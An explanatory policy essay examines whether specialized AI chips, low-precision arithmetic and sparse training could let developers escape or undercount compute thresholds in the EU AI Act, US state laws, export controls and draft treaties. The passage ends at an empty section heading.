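# Could specialized AI chips undermine compute thresholds?

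## Compute thresholds, AI chips and the case for concern

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power, or "compute", above which a rule about artificial intelligence (AI) applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, developers of a general-purpose AI model take on extra duties once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Other rules and proposals set thresholds for a cluster of connected chips or for a single chip. All of them date from years when most large AI models ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are programmable parallel processors first made for graphics, or on similar chips. Engineers can also build specialized accelerators, which do a narrower set of computations faster or with less energy. Whether such a chip could let someone train a dangerous AI system without triggering the rules depends on chip engineering, money and how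 the rules measure compute.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use large collections of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a passage of text into an output such as the next word. During training, the developer's computers run a huge amount of data through the network, measure the error in its predictions and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. Inference means using the trained network, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or draw a picture.

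One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but popular services give so many answers that inference ends up using most of the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. Companies with new AI chips therefore have good reason to aim them at inference, while compute thresholds mostly concern training.

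Both activities come down largely to one piece of arithmetic. A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products, and it does this once for every number in its output. With 1,000 numbers going in and 1,000 coming out, that makes a million multiplications and about as many additions. Mathematicians call this multiplying a vector by a matrix. In inference the data pass through the layers once, at a cost of about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how much each weight and each intermediate value contributed to the error, and this takes two more multiplications of the same size. For a standard network that uses all its weights on every token, the total is roughly

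training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens thus needs about 10^25 operations, which puts it at the European line.

Large matrix multiplications dominate neural network computation, and the networks also tolerate imprecise numbers well, as *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out in arguing for chips that compute with light. This appeals to chip designers because the same simple operation is repeated a huge number of times and need not be exact. Matrix multiplication dominates partly by historical accident, though. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), networks that suited GPUs attracted investment and software tools, which in turn favored more networks of that kind. A very different chip might suit very different networks.

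The unit for these counts is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the operations in a training run to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU now commonly used for comparison, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would take about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would take under 12 days. Real runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30% of peak speed, the figure Sastry and colleagues use in a cost estimate, the ten thousand chips would take about 39 days.

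### Why regulators count operations

Counting training operations is a cruder way to identify dangerous models than testing for dangerous abilities, but it has some practical advantages. Evaluators can test a model only after it exists, they have no standard method, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks one. Anyone can count operations in the same way for different models. Outsiders can check a developer's figure against its invoices, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Developers can also calculate the figure before training begins, because the formula above needs only the planned number of weights and tokens.

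A compute count is useful only if it is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found that a network's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers increase compute, data and size together, a pattern known as a scaling law. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. Early models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. That article recommends using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, not to reach a final judgment about them. It also describes the high cost of large training runs as an advantage, because a rule that applies only at that scale leaves universities and small firms alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million.

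Sastry and colleagues add that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The supply chain is also narrow. Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. This part of the case for compute thresholds is the most vulnerable to a change in hardware, because it assumes that chips capable of serious training will stay scarce, hard to hide and easy to recognize.

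Compute thresholds also have weaknesses unrelated to specialized chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adopts an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other weaknesses: developers can use more compute when a model answers, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute. All of these weaken the link between operations and ability, whatever chips are used. Specialized chips raise a separate concern, that the operations themselves could become cheaper, harder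 to count or easier to hide.

Compute thresholds remain on the policy agenda despite these concerns. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends them as one layer of control, alongside export controls and checks on who uses AI models and cloud computing.

### Three kinds of threshold

A training-run threshold applies to the total operations used to train a model, and the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP is the standing example.

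A cluster threshold applies to the combined speed of connected chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster in a single data center that had fast enough links between its machines and could exceed 10^20 operations per second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. The order also set a training-run threshold of 10^26 operations, which a cluster of that size would reach in a million seconds at full speed, or just under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but its two thresholds are still a good example of how a limit on speed can back up a limit on total operations.

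A chip threshold applies to the performance of a single chip, as in US export controls on sales to China. These controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A chip can usually process shorter numbers proportionally faster, so multiplying by bit length keeps TPP about the same whichever format the seller quotes.

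Whatever unit a rule uses, its drafters must also decide which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, treats this decision as a requirement of any such agreement. The study itself covers only AI accelerators and leaves consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to further research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications for model training as an unsolved problem.

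### From general chips to special ones

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is at the general end of the range. It can run any program but performs relatively few operations at a time. A GPU can perform thousands of operations in parallel if they are similar. Buyers of a field-programmable gate array can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture, whereas an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for one purpose. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is an ASIC for neural networks, though programmers can use it to train networks of many designs.

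Some firms go further, such as the start-up Etched, which has designed a chip called Sohu whose circuits follow the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Such a chip loses most of its value if developers move to another design. The most radical chips replace digital calculation with light, analog voltages or pulses like those of nerve cells. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a physical process do the computing directly, which avoids the overhead of keeping every step exact and synchronized, as digital chips do. Its proposed applications include sampling, optimization and neural-network inference.

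Today's data-center GPUs are already specialized. The H100 has circuits that only multiply matrices, and it has high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors use these distinctive features to tell AI chips from smartphone chips made with some of the same production processes. Because the GPU is already specialized, a new AI chip can gain only the efficiency that the GPU loses to its remaining generality.

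### The worry as an argument

The case for concern has four premises.

1. A specialized chip gains a lot over a GPU at training. This is false if the GPU's own matrix circuits have already captured most of the available gain. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives a sense of scale: a chip with a threefold advantage would strain the rules roughly as much as one more year of ordinary research does.

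2. The chip can do the training that makes a system dangerous. This is false if the narrowness that makes the chip fast also keeps it from that training, for example because it only suits inference or because the strongest systems no longer use the network design it was made for. There is also a less comforting way for the premise to lose its force. If ordinary GPUs can train the dangerous system while staying below every threshold, the special chip adds nothing to the danger.

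3. An actor outside the rules can afford the chip and have it made. This is false if the one-time design cost, meaning everything a firm spends before it sells or uses the first unit, exceeds what the actor can pay. It is also false if every foundry able to make the chip would refuse the order or report it.

4. The rule fails to count the chip's work, or the authorities fail to notice it. To defeat this premise one has to show two things: that the rule covers operations on any chip, and that officials can find the cluster or learn of the training run by other means. The first looks easy for a training-run threshold and a digital chip, since 10^25 operations on a custom chip are still 10^25 operations. It gets harder when the chip does not work in operations at all.

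If all four premises hold, someone could train a dangerous system without triggering any compute rule. The conclusion requires all four, so a reader who considers each one 50% likely and independent of the others should give it a one in sixteen chance.

They are not independent, however. Specializing a chip more narrowly makes it faster but limits the kinds of training it can do, so evidence of a very large gain may also be evidence that the chip is less useful. But a large gain makes concealment easier, because the same training needs fewer chips and less electricity. A government can afford the design cost more easily than a criminal group can, and it may also control the officials who would otherwise notice the training.

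### Who has raised it

In a February 2024 footnote, Sastry and colleagues judged that quantum computers were probably distant and poorly suited to training AI models. They considered neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, useful mainly for inference, and thought the chips would probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term. They considered optical computing mostly speculative. They concluded that new hardware might be more efficient, but developers would still need computing power.

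These judgments are now more than two years old, and they cover quantum, neuromorphic and optical chips but not the most obvious candidate, digital ASICs for training, which Google has used for years. The paper's main text does cite more specialized architectures, along with the steady growth in transistors per chip, as reasons why a dollar buys more operations every year. It also says that governing compute works best when a given ability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data center. A much better training chip would weaken the second and third conditions but not the first. As a remedy, the paper recommends that regulators review their thresholds and their lists of controlled technology at least once a year.

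Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted a model treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To enforce the ban, they had to define which hardware would be inspected, but they found no clear line between AI chips and other chips. They therefore measure a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to go into a monitored facility if its owner could configure it to train or run AI. Sixteen H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

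This definition works well for an unfamiliar chip, as long as inspectors can express its speed in the same unit. The treaty's production controls are more fragile because they rely on inspectors recognizing AI chips by their memory and matrix circuits, criteria the drafters describe as a snapshot of current designs. A chip with neither feature could leave the factory unnoticed, even though the treaty would cover a cluster of such chips once someone found it. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide. That detection problem would remain even if the rule counted every operation correctly.

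*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware, which computes in sparse pulses rather than a steady stream of FLOP. Its main hardware example is IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model of 3 billion weights with less delay and better energy efficiency than GPUs. But that was inference on a small, already trained model, and NorthPole used 4-bit integer operations, which a regulator could count if the rule included them. *The Giant Hippocampus* is sympathetic to brain-like designs but does not claim that current neuromorphic chips beat GPUs across the workloads of today's large models. Kashif and colleagues have a fair point about units of measurement, but the NorthPole result is not evidence of an advantage in training.

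## What each kind of threshold counts when the chip changes

A threshold stated in operations can still work after other chips replace GPUs if its wording covers the operations the new chips perform and someone can count them. This wording differs between rules more than a reader might expect from their round numbers.

### The wording of training-run thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used to train it, "measured in floating point operations", is greater than 10^25. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. American lawmakers set their threshold at 10^26 and count "integer or floating-point operations", which includes arithmetic on whole numbers.

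| Rule | Line | Operations counted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | floating point | duties in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | revoked in January 2025 |

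The American phrase appeared in the 2023 executive order and again in the definition in California's SB 53 (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act follows California almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and Illinois's frontier-AI law starts in 2027. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, which leaves the subject to the states (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

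The word "integer" matters because some specialized chips, such as IBM's NorthPole, compute with integers. Training on such a chip would count toward the American threshold but, on a literal reading, not toward the European one. New York's original bill, as posted on the State Senate's website, was broader still. It set the threshold at 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", and the "e.g." allowed for chips that do not calculate digitally at all. The amended text does not allow for them.

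Rules also differ on which stages of training count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU also counts other work, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor what scored well. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts. A developer who ran that work on specialized inference chips would therefore still have to add it to the total.

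None of the four definitions specifies a type of chip, but they do limit the type of model. The European and state rules cover only general-purpose models, whereas the executive order had a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The state laws have no equivalent, so if a chip were good only for training narrow biological models, those laws wouldn't cover the models trained on it, however many operations it performed.

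### Estimating the count

A developer can estimate training compute as six operations per weight per training token, regardless of the chip. If the network uses only some of its weights on each token, as many large ones now do, the developer counts only those weights.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization.

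Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Outsiders mostly depend on this second method because they rarely know a model's size or how much data it was trained on, but they may learn how many chips a company bought or how much electricity its data center draws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals to convert measured electricity use into an approximate number of operations. Inspectors would need to know how many operations the chip performs per unit of energy, which they know for an H100 but would have to guess for a secret chip.

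The authorities mostly do not make these estimates themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record the operations it performs, and engineers might adapt them for inspections. But the designer of a custom chip could leave such counters out.

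### One training run on three chips

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its cluster must sustain about 1.16 × 10^19 useful operations per second. An H100 with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s delivers about 396 trillion at 40% utilization, so the developer needs roughly 29,000 of them.

Now replace the H100 with a chip that performs three or ten times as many useful operations for the same electricity and the same price. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the power draw of a facility with 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. On those figures the run looks like this:

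| | H100 | Chip with 3× the efficiency | Chip with 10× the efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 29,000 | 9,800 | 2,900 |
| Power draw | 29 MW | 10 MW | 3 MW |
| Price of the chips | $910 million | $305 million | $91 million |
| Operations performed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

The last row determines whether a training-run threshold applies to the developer. It applies exactly as before, because a digital chip that is ten times as efficient still has to carry out the same multiplications and additions. The other rows show how much cheaper and less conspicuous the run has become. An inspector who learned that 2,900 chips had run for 100 days and assumed they were H100s would estimate 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the true figure and about level with the European threshold. The 3-megawatt building would also be harder to find, since satellite surveillance becomes unreliable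 below about 10 megawatts.

A rule that measures money is less stable than one that measures operations. The original RAISE Act applied to a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. The bill's drafters wanted developers to calculate that cost from average published US cloud prices. A private chip would therefore not have lowered it directly, but a general fall in cloud prices would have taken some models out of the law's scope. Lawmakers dropped the cost test in 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties now fall on "large frontier developers", companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

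The revenue test also leaves a gap. In New York, a company with less revenue that trains above 10^26 is still a "frontier developer". It must publish a basic report on its model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it need not write a safety framework. The clause that sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones names only large frontier developers. Few companies are likely to be in that position when a run of this size requires $910 million worth of chips, but many more could be if it required only $91 million worth. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

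### Cluster thresholds in the treaty proposals

When a cluster threshold backs up a training-run threshold, inspectors can ignore clusters that would need decades to reach the training limit and focus on larger ones. Proposed treaties set very different cluster thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the draft by Scher and colleagues with *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and with Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table below shows how long a cluster at the monitoring or licensing threshold, running at full speed, would take to use the amount of compute at which training runs are banned.

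| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | In H100s | Training-run ban | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | 10^27 FLOP | over 300 years |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | 10^27 FLOP | about 32 years |

Miotti and colleagues would also forbid any cluster above 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre any above 10^20. A cluster at Aguirre's upper limit could perform 10^27 operations in 116 days, so at that scale the proposal depends on its licensing system. A limit as low as 16 H100s protects mainly by keeping the hardware slow.

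These thresholds still work when the chip changes, because they are set in operations per second rather than numbers of chips. A chip ten times as fast as an H100 counts as ten H100-equivalents, so anyone who owns two is over the limit of 16. But inspectors would then have to find just two chips, which fit in a single server. *How to Catch a GPU* argues more generally that hardware progress fits the same amount of compute into smaller facilities, which makes any given threshold harder to enforce.

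A new chip might also do more training at the same counted speed. Cluster thresholds generally refer to peak speed; the revoked executive order specified "theoretical maximum computing capacity". If GPUs run at 40% utilization, a chip with the same peak speed and full utilization would do 2.5 times as much training while counting the same toward the threshold. Better utilization can't add more than that, and the gain is small compared with the differences between the three proposals.

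Peak speed can also mislead without any special chip, because a developer can train on a slower cluster for longer. The 29,000 H100s in the example have a combined peak of 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well under the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters. If the order were still in force, the developer would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

Scher and colleagues tried to write a definition that would still work as chips change. They set a separate limit on memory, so a group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the memory of 16 H100s, needs monitoring even if it computes slowly. They wanted to prevent people from spreading a large run over many small clusters. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links, or share a workload. The definition of an AI chip includes TPUs and hardware repurposed for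 AI, and they give 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips as an example of a covered cluster. In an emergency, the director of the treaty's technical body could also lower the cluster limit immediately for 30 days before the member governments had to agree.

The draft counts a chip as an AI chip only if it is made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced manufacturing process. This restriction matters little for digital chips, because older processes make them slow and power-hungry. But some proposed non-digital chips do not depend on the smallest transistors, and the drafters would have to amend the definition to cover any made with older processes.

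### What a chip threshold measures

Written out in full, the TPP formula that US export officials use, and that Scher and colleagues adopt, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula multiplies by 2 to count both operations. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers advertise the higher speed this allows, but the formula uses the speed without skipping.

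Entry 3A090 of the US export control list applies this measure. In the early 2025 version, its strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, a little under a third of the H100's. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The density test stops a designer from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The examples in a note to the entry go far beyond GPUs and include TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors (which calculate inside the memory itself) and ASICs in general. The entry therefore covers a start-up's custom training chip on the same terms as an Nvidia product.

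The entry covers only integrated circuits with "digital processing units", so it excludes purely analog or optical processors, however fast they are. It also exempts a chip with a TPP under 4,800, whatever its performance density, if the maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. Non-data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are covered, though some qualify for a lighter export procedure. These exceptions spare gaming hardware, but they also make part of the rule depend on a company's stated intentions, which reveal little about a chip that is never sold.

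A bigger limitation for specialized chips is that TPP measures speed, while much of what specialization offers is efficiency. The entry restricts neither a chip's electricity use nor its price. A small, cheap chip with a TPP of 1,500 is exempt even if it does far more training per dollar or per watt than an H100, and its buyer can connect thousands of them. Unlike with the other two kinds of threshold, a better chip could therefore fall outside the rule altogether. Each exempt chip would still be weak. Even one with a TPP just below 4,800, running at full utilization, would do only about three quarters of the useful work of an H100 at 40% utilization, so a large cluster would need more chips and more wiring between them.

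Someone also has to establish a chip's TPP before it leaves the factory, and with a custom design the customer may be the only one who knows it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), customers may misstate what a chip can do, contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze the design, and even engineers with the design file can find it hard to work out the performance. The bureau concluded that officials should rely more on facts that manufacturers can verify, namely the production process and the number of transistors. Its rule therefore requires a license for many advanced chips unless, for example, their designer is on an approved list. For specialized chips, the production process and transistor count work better than a performance test, because neither depends on what the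 chip is for.

### Who crosses a fixed line

More efficient hardware lets more developers reach a training-run threshold, but it never takes a model below one. Better algorithms can, because they let a developer build a model with the same abilities using fewer operations. The two trends call for different remedies, although people often cite them together as reasons why thresholds become outdated.

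In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper compute. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that those with the largest budgets can train better models than before. At the prices above, a group that spends $100 million on H100s can perform about 10^25 operations in 100 days, and a company that spends $10 billion can perform about 10^27. If both obtain chips that are ten times as efficient, the group reaches 10^26 and the company 10^28. The group can then train models that were out of its reach, but the company can still perform 100 times as many operations.

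Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the biggest spenders will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare before others catch up. This lead helps if a defender's AI system can find and repair software flaws before an attacker's weaker system exploits them. It helps less if a model above some fixed level can assist in making a biological weapon, because the attacker only needs to reach that level.

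The argument also assumes that everyone can buy the better chip. A secret chip held by one group outside the leading companies would produce only the access effect. The leaders would gain nothing, so their experience would provide no warning. An in-house chip at a leading company would instead widen that company's lead. Concern about thresholds should therefore focus less on efficient chips in general than on those that only an unregulated developer has.

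Ordinary progress already pushes many developers over the existing thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26 in April 2025. They expected 103 to 306 above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. Their forecast relies partly on an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient every year. At that rate, a specialized chip with a threefold advantage is a little over two years ahead of the general trend, and one with a tenfold advantage is about four and a half years ahead. Regulators who plan for the trend will eventually face the same costs and cluster sizes, but a sudden jump would give them less time to adapt.

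Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, rejects fixed thresholds on more basic grounds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold written into law now is likely to miss dangerous models built later. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computing at the time of use all make a model more capable without adding much to its training total. Some later models support the point. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both totals are below the European threshold, though Scher and colleagues describe the models as close to the frontier of 2025.

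The usual reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* proposes combining it with a way of updating the number. Treating the threshold as a filter answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a developer whose model proves harmless in testing has lost little. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody examines a model that falls below the threshold. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. When the number of operations is unknown, the Commission may consider training cost, duration and energy use instead. Two of those three indicators would be misleadingly low for a model trained on a very efficient chip.

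The AI Act also lets the Commission change the threshold itself, and lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the possible reasons. It is less clear whether more efficient hardware should raise or lower the threshold. If 10^25 operations become cheap and common, a higher threshold would keep regulators from having to oversee many minor models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. But if the concern is that less careful developers can now afford to train a dangerous model, cheaper hardware is not a reason to exempt them.

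Hooker would replace fixed numbers with thresholds that move as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk. Kumar and Manning tested one version of a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a small office to examine. The drawback is that the threshold rises whenever the leading developers' chips improve. Once the largest run passed 10^27 operations, a model trained with 10^26 would no longer be covered, although it would be no less dangerous than before.

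## Chips whose arithmetic is hard to count

Every compute threshold depends on being able to count a chip's operations. Sastry and colleagues see ease of measurement as one advantage of regulating compute, which they say "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is nearly true for a GPU that multiplies 16-bit numbers. It is less true for chips that use shorter numbers or skip part of the work, and some chips do their arithmetic without digital circuits.

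### What counts as one operation

An operation is one multiplication or one addition of two numbers. Computing one output from 1,000 inputs takes 1,999 operations, but engineers round this to 2,000 because digital chips usually pair each multiplication with an addition. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, counts the same way in its TPP formula, citing industry convention.

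One commenter on the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 chip threshold objected that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations". Another pointed out that the rule also counted manipulations of single bits, which could include almost any data processing. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP), which counts only multiply-accumulate steps.

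Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and TPP corrects for this. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. A training-run threshold doesn't correct for number length, so 10^26 operations count the same at 4 bits as at 16, although at 4 bits they may take only a quarter of the chip time they would at 16 bits.

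Switching to shorter numbers makes a training run faster and cheaper but doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so it doesn't help a developer stay below a training-run threshold. The exception is the European threshold, if read literally as counting only floating-point operations. Chips can handle 4-bit numbers either as integers or in a floating-point format, which includes an exponent that sets the scale, and only the floating-point operations would count.

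Many chips multiply numbers of different lengths, such as a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input. TPP is calculated from the longer of the two, so a chip that performs 300 trillion of these operations per second, counting both multiplications and additions, has a TPP of 4,800 rather than 1,200. This rule prevents sellers from getting a low rating by quoting only the length of the weights. Some designers of in-memory chips instead multiply the two lengths, which is a reasonable measure of the work a circuit does but would give regulators very different numbers.

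Operations are harder to count when a network's weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying by one of these values means keeping a number, dropping it or reversing its sign, so the chip needs no multiplier. If a third of the weights are zero, running the network takes about 0.67 additions per weight instead of the usual two operations.

The savings are smaller in training because the simple weights help when the chip runs the network forward and when it carries the error back, but working out how to change each weight still requires ordinary multiplication. The strict total is therefore 0.67 + 0.67 + 2, or about 3.3 operations per weight per token instead of six. A developer who counted this way would report 5.6 × 10^25 operations for a run that the standard formula puts at 10^26. TPP has a similar problem. Adding a number multiplied by −1, 0 or 1 is sensibly counted as a multiply-accumulate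 step however the circuit does it, but the rule does not make this explicit, so one could argue that a chip without multipliers performs no such steps.

Sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, also make a chip's arithmetic hard to count. The H100 can skip half the multiplications if the zeros follow a regular pattern, which doubles its advertised 16-bit speed from 989 to 1,979 trillion operations per second. TPP uses the lower figure, the dense rating, which is fair for a GPU that mostly runs networks with few zeros. But the dense rating can be far too low for a chip that can skip every zero, wherever it falls. On a network with 90% zeros, such a chip could do the work of an ordinary chip rated up to ten times as high.

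### When fewer operations give the same ability

Better definitions can fix a miscount, but they don't help if a new chip makes it practical to use a training method that reaches the same ability with fewer operations, because the lower count is then correct.

Training in 4-bit numbers mostly does not have this effect. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, keeping some sensitive layers at 16 bits and doing most of the remaining multiplications at 4. Its prediction error, or loss, stayed within 1% of an equivalent 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended about 1.5% higher. Both models scored about 62.6% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Early measurements of scaling laws suggested that doubling the compute lowers loss by about 3%, so a 1.5% gap is equivalent to losing roughly a quarter of the compute. Each 4-bit operation therefore achieved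 slightly less than an 8-bit one, and a regulator who counted them equally would have erred on the side of caution.

The Nvidia run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, far below the legal thresholds. In 2026 the company released Nemotron 3 Super, which it had pretrained in the same 4-bit format on 25 trillion tokens. That model has 120 billion weights but uses only 12 billion on each token, so its pretraining took about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia trained both models on its own GPUs. General AI chips therefore now support low-precision training, so a specialized chip has less to gain from it.

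Less evidence supports training with even shorter numbers. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025, has 2 billion weights, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. It performs about as well as ordinary models of its size. But the developers had to keep a more precise copy of every weight during training, because each adjustment is too small to move a weight from one of the three values to the next. The savings come mainly when people use the finished model.

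Sparse training can reduce the total number of operations. In 2023 Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, trained a language model of 1.3 billion weights with 75% of them held at zero. This cut the pretraining operations by a factor of 2.5, with little loss of accuracy after a final stage in which all the weights were active. Nobody has shown that the saving holds at a much larger scale, but if it did, a run of 10^26 operations would shrink to 4 × 10^25, below the American threshold but above the European one. The Cerebras model is tiny by current standards, and the largest language models already use only a fraction of their weights on each token, so sparse training may save less on them.

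Developers don't always need a special chip for such savings. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites Pixelfly, a 2021 method for training sparse image models, as evidence that operation counts are a poor guide to ability. Pixelfly arranges the zeros in blocks so that ordinary GPUs can exploit them. The size of the saving is unclear because the 2024 paper gives the average cut in training operations as 200%, which is impossible. In the paper's other example, which needed no sparsity, researchers raised the accuracy of one family of image models from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year while cutting the operations by 42%. A chip that made sparse training practical would add to this trend, and regulators would notice only if they tested models below the threshold.

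### Computing with currents and light

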